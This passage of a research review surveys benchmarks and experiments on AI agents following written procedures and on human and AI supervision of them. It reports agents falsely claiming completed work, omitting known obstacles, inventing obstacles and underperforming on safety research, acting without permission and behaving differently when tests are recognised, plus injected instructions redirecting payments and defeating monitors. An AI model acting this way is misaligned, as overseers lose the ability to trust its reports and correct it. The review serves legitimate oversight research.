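*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes APEX, a system that reverses the usual roles by having AI supervise a person who carries out the procedure. APEX follows people making tiny devices in a cleanroom. Its AI models describe what the cameras on the worker's headset show, estimate which step the worker has reached, compare the worker's actions with the procedure and display warnings.

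APEX is not a formal checker, because it has to infer the worker's actions from images and may lose track of the current step. A monitor for a software agent receives an exact list of actions. APEX identified the current step 51% more accurately than general-purpose AI models, partly because it keeps a memory of earlier images. These help because a single image of a closed chamber does not show whether the worker skipped the previous step.

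Lin and colleagues tested four errors in an eight-step etching procedure: opening the chamber too early, entering wrong settings, starting before the setup was complete, and stopping too soon. APEX recognised them with an average accuracy of 96%. In one case, the worker entered 100 watts for 10 seconds instead of 50 watts for 30 seconds, and the headset displayed the correct values. The test used selected errors from one procedure, so the accuracy figure does not show how often APEX would interrupt a full day of correct work. Workers also have to look at the instruments regularly so that the cameras can read them, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this may interrupt the work.

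Novices who had only the equipment manual often failed to finish the etching, while those with APEX, in their first session, performed about as well as experienced users. This could greatly help a laboratory short of experts. But the novices wore the headset throughout, so the result does not show whether they learned the procedure or only followed prompts. A second session without the headset would help answer that.

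### What the rules leave out

A formal check can catch only the hazards that its model can represent. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their declared conditions did not cover, such as an approval that had expired or a file that another job had just started to use. The condition check missed all five every time. The database model above has the same limitation, because none of its five facts could represent a sale that starts at midnight.

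The information that reaches the monitor may also be false. Kekatos and colleagues tested a simple check on where a payment's recipient came from, and found that one planted line of text could defeat it in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Zheng and colleagues' safeguard allowed unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions when it relied on a record number supplied by the agent, and in none when the system stored the number itself. The database monitor should therefore check directly in the database whether writes have stopped, and not rely on the agent's report.

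Many instructions are too vague to turn into rules. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose "material" conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can count the days, but deciding what is material takes judgement. A program that only looked for a mention of a conflict would approve disclosures that nobody had assessed. Even a rule that seems clear can have two readings. Yu and colleagues used an airline policy that required a customer's confirmation before changes. The unguarded agent's violation rate was 66.3% if each change needed its own "yes", but 36.8% if one "yes" covered a batch. Whoever writes a policy should settle such questions before anyone turns it into code.

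Finally, an action can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. In the banking tests by Yu and colleagues, attackers hid instructions in material the agent read, telling it to send them money. The rules allowed payments only to people the customer had named or paid before, and blocked every payment to the attackers. But in 8 of 288 attacks, the agent sent the money to someone the customer had paid before, which broke no rule. An executor could also carry out all eight steps of the database change in order, but on the wrong shop's database. Unless the preconditions included the shop's name, the monitor would allow every step, and the engineer at the hold point would have to notice the mistake.

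## Tests of AI agents on written procedures

A team's need for such a monitor depends on how often the agent would break the procedure without one. Since 2025, researchers have built several benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) in which an AI agent gets a written policy or operating procedure, software tools and a request from a simulated customer or colleague. Most score only the records the agent leaves behind, but a few also score the steps it took.

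### Booking a driving test

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, built a benchmark that scores both, which they later renamed SOPBench, after "standard operating procedure". It has 663 tasks in five settings, one of which is a US motor vehicle department. A task there works like this:

1. The researchers write a rule. The agent may book a driving test only if the customer is at least 16, is eligible to take the test and has asked for a valid time slot.
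2. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives eight combinations, and only one of them permits the booking. An AI model writes customer records and requests for different combinations.
3. The agent reads the rule in plain English and deals with the request, using tools that look up the facts and make the booking.
4. A conventional program applies the same rule to the same records and works out what should have happened.

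To pass, the agent must never act when a condition fails, must leave the database as the program would, and must make every required check before it acts. The last requirement rules out lucky guesses. If the agent books a valid slot for an eligible 17-year-old without looking up the customer's age, the database is correct, but the same agent would also book a test for a 15-year-old.

In early 2025, GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it acts, passed 92% of the healthcare tasks, compared with 74% for GPT-4o, but it was too expensive for the researchers to test in the other four settings. Agents did worse when customers tried to talk them out of a rule, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate in healthcare fell to about 25%. These models are now old, and given o1's score, current models can probably pass nearly all the healthcare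 tasks.

### Right results by the wrong route

In tau-bench, a widely used benchmark, the agent works for an airline or an online shop under a written policy while an AI model plays the customer. The standard score depends mainly on the final result. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) asked six questions about each successful run, including whether the agent's actions followed the policy and whether it had done what it told the customer. They used GPT-5 to answer the questions from the transcripts.

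About 27% of GPT-5's successes failed on at least one question, as did 78% of Mistral-Large-3's successes in the airline tasks. By the standard score, GPT-5 completed 58% of the shop tasks in all four attempts, but it completed only 24% in all four without a violation.

The 27% overstates how often GPT-5 reached the right result through forbidden actions. Forbidden actions made up 35% of its violations in the airline successes, and wrong statements about the policy made up another 30%. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94% of them. They could not tell from this review how many violations GPT-5 had missed.

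A similar analysis, *Willful Disobedience* (2026), found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored perfectly on tau-bench's successor. But Claude's most common violation was writing to the customer and issuing a command in the same message, which doesn't necessarily affect the result. Counting violations without considering their severity gives this the same weight as skipping the backup test.

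### Scores in late 2026

Newer benchmarks use longer tasks and stronger models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox-Bench, which has 507 requests from customers and staff in retail, travel, car insurance, banking and consulting. In one consulting task, an employee asks to join their remaining onboarding courses. The agent has to check which courses the employee already has, add only the missing ones, and leave the request open until the employee finishes them.

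Companies have built two of the other recent benchmarks. Atomicwork, which sells AI agents for IT departments, co-developed ITSMBench (Atomicwork, 2026). Rox built Revenue Bench to test sales work, according to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026). ShellBench covers personal tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

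| Benchmark | Date | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITSMBench | August 2026 | 89 IT service requests | The best model completed 50.6% |
| ThinkingBox-Bench | About September 2026 | 507 business requests | Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of attempts, GPT-5.4 65.4%, GPT-6 Astra 58.3% |
| ShellBench | Late 2026 | Everyday personal tasks | GPT-6 Astra, the best model, succeeded three times out of three on fewer than half |
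| Revenue Bench | December 2026 | 36 sales tasks | Leading models fully completed about 30% |

None of these tests is close to solved. Leading models averaged about 85% to 91% on Revenue Bench, but that score includes credit for partly finished work, so a model can average high and still leave many procedures incomplete. ThinkingBox-Bench and Revenue Bench may also understate how often agents break procedures. ThinkingBox-Bench doesn't check the steps an agent takes, so an agent that correctly guessed the employee's missing courses would pass. ShellBench does score safety requirements, and about 10% of the attempts that produced the right result still broke at least one of them.

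Li, Ko and colleagues had each model attempt every task 20 times. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an agent with Opus 5's success rate would succeed on all 20 attempts at about 0.03% of the tasks. Opus 5 did so on 47.5%. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, which confirms the earlier suspicion that an agent's runs are not independent.

This affects how much a team can learn from one rehearsal. If Opus 5 succeeds once on a randomly chosen task, there is a 71% chance that the task is one it never failed. For Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that completed 52% of attempts, the chance is only 21%. Qwen succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 11%, so one successful rehearsal is much weaker evidence that it will succeed consistently.

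### How agents depart from the procedure

The benchmarks classify failures differently, so they can't show what share of failures are skipped steps, steps done in the wrong order, or any other single type. They do give some idea of which types are common.

Agents leave out part of a job more often than they skip all of it. Averaged across models, the agent looked everything up and then changed nothing in only 2.9% of failed ThinkingBox runs. In tau-bench, Kimi-K2-Thinking left out an average of about 0.7 required actions per task, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for GPT-5. Atomicwork reports that agents often find the right solution to an IT problem but leave follow-up actions undone. These missed follow-ups resemble the postcompletion errors people make. In the database change, the step most obviously at risk is again step 8, restoring the alerts.

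The largest category of failures in ThinkingBox, at 80%, consists of runs in which the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup. In some of these runs, the agent carried on as if the action had succeeded. The category accounts for 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 66% of those of the much weaker Mistral-Large-3. But because GPT-6 Astra fails less often, these failures occur in about 40% of all its runs, compared with about 63% for Mistral-Large-3.

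Wrongly updating a record after a successful command was the main problem in about 1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, compared with 22% for the older o3-pro. But each failed run has only one label, so some runs with wrong updates may be counted in the larger category.

Order errors get the least separate attention. AgentOrca includes rules with a fixed sequence, such as checking that a customer has a registered vehicle before checking its insurance, but its pass rate does not distinguish order errors from other failures. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that speak with customers, has a useful scoring rule for irreversible steps. Where the instructions require confirmation, the agent must look up the facts, then pause for confirmation before making a change such as cancelling a booking.

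Agents also add steps. In the tau-bench runs, GPT-5, acting as judge, flagged 67 unnecessary actions and 171 harmful or forbidden ones. Comparison with the tasks' lists of expected actions confirmed about 90% of each.

False reports of completion are a separate failure because they can follow any of the others. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers that it would make a change, got their agreement and never issued the command. Mistral-Large-3 sometimes made up prices and confirmation numbers. A customer or supervisor who read only the conversation would have no reason to suspect either problem.

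### When the instructions have changed

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do with a new version of a tool after they have used the old one. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting in a calendar that lists participants under "attendees". A new version of the calendar calls this field "guests". For the next meeting, the agent receives an updated tool description that lists "guests", but it writes "attendees" again. The calendar accepts the command, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting with no participants. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the meeting.

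The experiment tested six models, none of them among the strongest available, with a calendar, a task list and a mail program. In some trials the documentation fully described the current version. In others it left out the meaning of a value. For instance, it gave priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 was the highest.

| What the agent had done before | Success with full documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
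|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88–100% | 63% |
| One task on the current version | 100% | 100% |
| One task on the other version | 26–49% | 23% |

Even modest models could therefore almost always follow current instructions on these short tasks, as long as they had no outdated experience. Models with outdated experience did worse than models with no experience. They searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, and one model noticed that a field had disappeared from the tool's description but reasoned, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." When models had the full documentation, they reported that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs.

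The agents' success rate fell as they gained experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Agents that kept their experience in a memory file instead of in the conversation were less affected but still lost 20 to 30 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues also tried several remedies, starting from a success rate of 46% with full documentation:

- An update notice and a version number raised success only to 50%.
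- An instruction to check the documentation, placed in the agent's standing instructions, lowered it to 29%.
- The same instruction beside the request raised it to 99%, but barely helped when the documentation was incomplete.
- An instruction to read back the stored result and correct it raised success to 91%, or to 69% with incomplete documentation. It more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

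People can also revert to an old version of a procedure, as the first officer in the mixed fleet of 737s perhaps did. Xu and colleagues compare their result with the Einstellung effect, in which people keep using a familiar method when a simpler one is available, but they don't claim that the two share a mechanism. A person's habit usually builds up with practice and can't be deleted, whereas these agents reverted after a single task, and their "habit" was text in a conversation or a file. A database team that revises step 3 could therefore remove the agent's notes on the old step before the next run. Even with incomplete documentation, a newcomer succeeded far more often than an agent with outdated experience. The team would do better to keep the notes on other matters, because agents without their earlier experience completed only 3% to 10% of tasks that depended on it.

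Instructions can also change while the agent is working. Yu (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested six strong models on web tasks in which the user added, revised or withdrew a requirement partway through, and found that handling these changes well remained difficult. When a requirement changes, the agent may already have changed something it has to undo. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that updates arriving while a model was still reasoning often reduced its performance sharply. That study used maths and coding problems, and only models whose reasoning the researchers could interrupt, which excluded the main commercial ones. Both results are reasons to stop the database change at a hold point before correcting the agent, and to check what it has already done.

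A written policy can also conflict with what the organisation wants. *PolicyBank* (2026) uses tasks in tau-bench whose expected answers contradict the written policy. In one, the expected answer is to cancel insured flights for reasons other than health or weather. *PolicyBank* treats these answers as the real requirements, though other researchers might correct the mismatches as errors. Each task is followed by related ones that test whether the agent has updated its understanding. An agent that can do this would be useful when a manual is out of date. It would also need close supervision, since it could learn a wrong exception from one misleading case and apply it on every later run.

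### Obstacles missing from the report

In November 2026 OpenAI released two new models and announced that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's technical report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles", so the models had not overlooked them.

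Suppose the spare machine is down when the agent reaches step 4 of the database change. The agent skips the backup test, alters the tables and reports that it has made a backup, altered the tables and checked the data. Every statement is true, so comparing the report with the log would reveal no false claim. The engineer would have to notice that the backup test is missing, and omissions are the errors people find hardest to see. A report form with a line for each of the eight steps would help, because the agent would have to leave step 4 blank, report the problem or make a false statement that a log could disprove.

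OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A team that uses the same model in other software may not get the same benefit.

AI models' reports of their own work have not become steadily more accurate from one model to the next. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra fabricated completed work much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken, according to Mother Jones's *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Each new version of a model should therefore be tested again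 for both how it acts and how accurately it reports its actions.

Agents can also report obstacles that do not exist. OpenAI researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra doing this on AI safety research, where it also added unnecessary prerequisites and abandoned solutions that worked. In their follow-up test, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the researchers presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented matching work as improving AI capabilities. The researchers have no evidence that this was strategic. The problem may be specific to safety research, but it is a reason to check an agent's explanation for a delay as well as its claims of success. Finding out how well people can spot such errors requires experiments with human supervisors.

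### Simulated offices and real work

A benchmark score can misstate an agent's performance even on the benchmark's own tasks. Cao and colleagues found tau-bench tasks that penalised legitimate alternatives. In others, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action and was scored as successful by accident. Such cases were few, but they make small differences between high scores hard to interpret.

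Simulated work also leaves out some of what makes real work difficult. The ThinkingBox customers are cooperative and never change their goals, and the researchers removed tasks with ambiguous aims. Both choices make scoring fairer, but ambiguous requests are common in real offices. Some benchmarks start from real material. Experts based the procedures in *SOP-Bench* (2025) on industrial ones, and ShellBench's developers drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents. Even these benchmarks do not give realistic failure rates, because designers usually choose tasks hard enough to show differences between models. An agent that fails a third of a benchmark may fail far fewer of a firm's routine requests.

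The software that runs a model can change its score considerably. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% on ShellBench in one agent program and 38% in another, and which of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher also depended on the program. A team choosing between models should therefore test them in the software it will use.

Training a model on tasks like those in a benchmark can also raise its score. After Li, Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with rewards from ThinkingBox, it completed 61% of attempts, up from 52%, and overtook GPT-6 Astra. The gain may reflect real skill at office procedures, but showing that would require a test on unrelated procedures.

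Researchers can also hide a failure unintentionally. Xu and colleagues gave some agents a history written by the researchers, in which the earlier task ended with a check of the result. These agents copied the check, and 88% of them succeeded after the tool changed, compared with 46% of the agents that had done the earlier task themselves. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. According to OpenAI's report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, so its behaviour in tests may be a poorer guide to its behaviour at work.

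The database team could get a more relevant estimate by having the agent rehearse the revised procedure on a copy of the shop's data, with the notes it kept from real runs of the old procedure. The rehearsal should look like an ordinary night's work, and the team should switch off the spare machine on some runs to see whether the agent mentions it.

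## Experiments on supervising AI agents

An agent's omission or false report does much less harm if the supervisor notices it in time. Several recent experiments test whether people notice such errors, usually by giving them runs with known errors. Some vary the trace, the record the supervisor sees of the agent's plan, actions and stated reasons. Others vary when the agent stops for a check.

### Errors that people miss in a trace

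*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent uses a web browser on a person's behalf. The person can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse irreversible actions. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, and many accepted wrong results:

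- Adding a pizza to an online basket went wrong in one of nine attempts. The trace listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two.
- Collecting every tuna appetizer from a recipe site went wrong in five of ten attempts, mostly because the agent did not scroll through the appetizer section.
- Working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

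Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, and some examined the steps only if that answer seemed odd. One participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The second study therefore tested three shorter summaries of finished runs. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The Citation summary was a short text that justified the answer, with links to screenshots. The Specification was a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by the agent's assumptions.

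| Summary | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so part of the difference may be due to the tasks. The Specification also took longest, and participants went back to the full trace more often when they used it.

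For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace and linked each item to the relevant actions and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four runs with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the runs gave wrong answers. The effect size in the table, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

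| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two right answers with the ordinary interface and none with the new one. So the new design did not help them catch more errors, and it made them more confident about the ones they missed. The time saving could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero.

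### Why a reasonable process misled people

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, their most common reason was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. But an outline of the process shows only the method, and many of the errors were in the details of a single step. For example, looking up the ticket prices, multiplying by four visits and comparing the total with the cost of the passes is a good method, even if the agent made up one of the prices. The Flowchart showed the method most prominently, and people who used it recognised the fewest wrong answers.

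Evidence on the screen could also mislead participants. Some concluded that the agent had met every requirement because each one had a screenshot. Others checked the arithmetic, which was easy to verify, and missed an error elsewhere. It is hard to tell from a list of actions what the agent failed to do, such as opening a better source.

Another weakness of the new interface was that the researchers wrote its checklist by hand from the agent's trace, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. A computer-based procedure has the same fault if it marks an unreadable backup as tested.

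*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. An engineer supervising the database change might read that the agent backed up both databases, loaded the copies and counted the records, and approve because they would have done the same. It would be better to ask what would look different if a step had failed. If the agent had loaded last night's backup by mistake, the time on the copy would be wrong, and the engineer can look that up.

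### When to check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, such as booking a hotel and editing an image. Participants usually went through the same cycle:

1. Confirm: they compared the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it was wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first error.
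3. Correct: they told the agent what to do differently.
4. Redo: the agent repeated that step and everything after it.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking the agent's work only at the end, because it had often gone wrong long before. But checking every step was no better, and one participant said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself".

The researchers then built a model that places checks to minimise the expected time. If there are n steps between two checks and each step succeeds with probability p, the first error falls on step m with probability pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p). The person then inspects m steps to find it, and the agent redoes n − m + 1 steps. More checks take time on every run, but they shorten the search and the redoing when there is an error.

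Take an eight-step task in which a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step during the search takes 3 seconds and redoing a step takes 20. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With a single check at the end, the average cost per run is:

- 10 seconds for the check
- 5.7 seconds for a second check after a correction, which 57% of runs need
- 6.8 seconds for inspecting an average of 2.25 steps
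- 57.5 seconds for redoing an average of 2.87 steps

That makes 80 seconds, assuming that redone steps always succeed. The same calculation gives these costs for evenly spaced checks:

| Number of checks | Steps 90% reliable | Steps 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at the end) | 80 s | 19 s |
| 2 | 68 s | 25 s |
| 4 | 74 s | 44 s |
| 8 (every step) | 106 s | 83 s |

With the less reliable agent, one extra check halfway is worth the time it takes, but checking every step is worse than checking only at the end. With the more reliable agent, even the halfway check wastes time. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a 16-step task, where a single check at the end was best when each step was 99% reliable.

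In the full model, redone steps can also fail, and each step has its own reliability. In one example, the first two of five steps succeed 70% of the time and the other three 85% to 90%. Once step 1 is confirmed, the best schedule is to check after steps 2 and 3 and then only at the end.

In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, the model's schedule reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, compared with checking only at the end. The schedule saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when the error came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the extra checks.

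That comparison covered only runs with an error. At the reliabilities the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no error. Extra checks would only slow those runs down, so the average time saved in practice would be smaller.

The model also assumes that people always recognise an error when they check, but the Magentic-UI participants missed nearly half of the wrong answers. A missed error would be a particular problem because, once a step passes a check, the model treats all earlier steps as correct and starts later searches after that point.

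The model accounts only for time, which is a more serious limitation for procedures with irreversible steps. For a 99% reliable agent, it would place the only check on the database change at the end, after the agent has altered the tables. If a bad alteration took ten hours to repair, a 1% chance of it would add six minutes on average, far more than a ten-second check. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

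### Editing the plan and overseeing its execution

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two earlier points of control. An agent based on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Of the 248 participants, some could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

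Neither kind of control improved participants' judgement of when to trust the agent. In every group, about half of the judgements about plans were right. In the three tasks with flawed plans, no more than 27% of any group distrusted the plan.

Editing sometimes repaired a plan. The plan for two currency exchanges put both in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of the exchanges. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But people also damaged good plans. Success at setting an alarm fell from 89–95% without editing to 75–82% with it.

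Overseeing the execution helped most in the task of planning a trip to Japan, where the plan was good but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23% when participants could correct the agent's actions. Across all six tasks, 56% of results were right when participants had control over both the plan and its execution, and 54% when they had neither, so the extra work improved accuracy very little. People with more control also reported a higher workload and less confidence.

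The study's design caused some of this. Participants could not change the plan once execution had started, so someone who noticed the missing currency exchange could not add it. But approving a plan also has limits. Even with a plan of the highest quality, the agent failed in 235 of 717 runs. A current agent would make far fewer such errors, but someone reviewing its plan still couldn't see a wrong value that the agent enters later.

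### What an approval request should show

A request to approve a single action can be just as misleading. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the file name look fine, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with individual invoice rows.

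The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four versions of the approval request. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Also the exact command | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
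| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

In the last version, the statement of the combined effect would be, for instance, that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that approval will send it to the auditor. The gain over the log alone is uncertain, because the adjusted reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

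At the hold point before step 5, the engineer might read in such a statement that the backup began three minutes before writes stopped, so restoring it would lose the orders placed in between. The engineer could then recognise the sequence error without reconstructing it from the log. However, the program that writes the statement has to find the problem first. Hossain and colleagues tested their program separately, and it detected 89% of 120 violations.

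Fuller requests also take more time. If ten of a thousand requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would stop about three more unsafe actions with the fullest version than with the short description, but they would also wrongly refuse about 60 more legitimate ones and take nearly five hours longer. The extra detail is worthwhile for requests to alter tables, but hardly for requests to silence alerts.

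Setting rules in advance is one way to reduce the number of approval requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without a software background. They supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve or reject each action, another had an AI model review the actions, and a third set rules such as "never delete" or "ask before spending". The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking about each action and 14.5 points less than the AI review.

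The people in this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved most of the overreach. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't establish why this group approved more overreach than people who saw every action. But the reported figures imply that even those who saw every action let roughly 40% of the overreach through.

### AI models as supervisors

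Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested whether AI models can supervise other agents. Small AI models worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. A supervising model could replace one of the worker's actions with a better one. Scoring worked as follows:

1. A program restores the back office to its state just before the chosen action.
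2. It carries out the supervisor's replacement and lets the worker continue alone, five times.
3. It does the same with the worker's original action.
4. The score is the difference between the two success rates, in percentage points.

The comparison in step 3 matters because a worker sometimes recovers on a second try, and the supervisor should not get credit for that.

In one test, 13 models were given 62 complete failed runs and were told that each had failed. Grok 4.7 scored highest with 51.3 points, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest with 32.3. No two models' scores differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort, and Haiku scored 47.4 at full effort.

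In the other test, five supervisors watched the same 62 runs, plus 25 successful ones, as they unfolded, without knowing how any would end. They could intervene once per run, either right before an irreversible action or when the worker was about to declare the task complete. The net score deducts five points for every intervention.

| Supervisor | Repair after the failure | Repair during failing runs | Needless interventions in 25 good runs | Net score over all runs |
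|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the better models at repairing a failure afterwards but the worst at preventing one, and the gap of 14.5 points was significant. It tended to intervene early by making the worker read a document or an order, which left the worker to make the later decision itself, where it could repeat its mistake. A team that wants a live supervisor should therefore test models on live supervision rather than on explaining old failures.

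Needless interventions did almost no harm in themselves. They raised the success rate of good runs by 0 to 0.8 points, depending on the supervisor. Usually the supervisor issued a refund or sent an email in place of the worker, and the worker then finished the task.

A badly chosen intervention can still make the worker more likely to fail. In one failed run from the first test, nine of the 13 models rewrote an incomplete email to a customer, and after each rewrite the worker succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of the preceding refund, and the worker failed in all five. It had succeeded in three of five when the refund was left unchanged.

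Needless interventions would be a bigger problem if each one called an engineer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are heading for failure, and a supervisor intervenes in all 50 and in 12% of the good runs, which is DeepSeek's rate. It would call the engineer 164 times, 114 of them needlessly. The 12% comes from three out of only 25 good runs, so the true rate could be quite different.

A model checking another copy of itself evidently doesn't have to repeat every mistake that copy made. DeepSeek had been the worker in 41 of the 62 failed runs, yet as supervisor it intervened in all 62 and was among the best at repairing them. It reasoned at length before each decision and saw what the software had returned as well as the worker's account, so a copy that reads only a summary may do much worse.

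### Comparing the designs

No experiment has compared all four common designs with the same people and tasks, so any ranking has to combine results from different settings.

| Design | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | Missing steps, wrong order, a misunderstood goal | Errors in carrying out a good plan | Editing repaired one flawed plan for a few people and spoiled some good ones |
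| Approving each step | A wrong command before it runs | Harm that builds up over several steps | People approved many unsafe actions, even with the exact command in view |
| Checking only before irreversible steps | Damage that nobody can repair later | Wasted work on reversible steps, omissions that trigger no check | Promising with AI supervisors, but untested with people |
| Reviewing at the end | Missing or wrong results | Anything already beyond repair | People accepted nearly half of the wrong answers |

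Checking before irreversible steps seems the best starting point, mainly because it keeps the checks few enough for each to be thorough. Products already vary their checks by risk. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previews or approval for high-impact actions, and suggests that a log and a later check may be enough for low-risk ones. It also recommends that agents prefer drafts and trial runs, so that there is less to approve.

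This design also needs a check at the end, because an agent that forgets the last step never triggers one. Canale and Soulis added a check at the point where the worker declares that it has finished. When they tested diagnosis after a failure, models chose to correct that final step 117 times, mostly where a single action was missing, and the worker then succeeded in 90% of those cases.

For the database change, the engineer could review the plan whenever the procedure is revised, open the backup at the hold point before step 5, and check the alerts and the shop itself before accepting that the run is complete.

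### Small samples, short tasks and older agents

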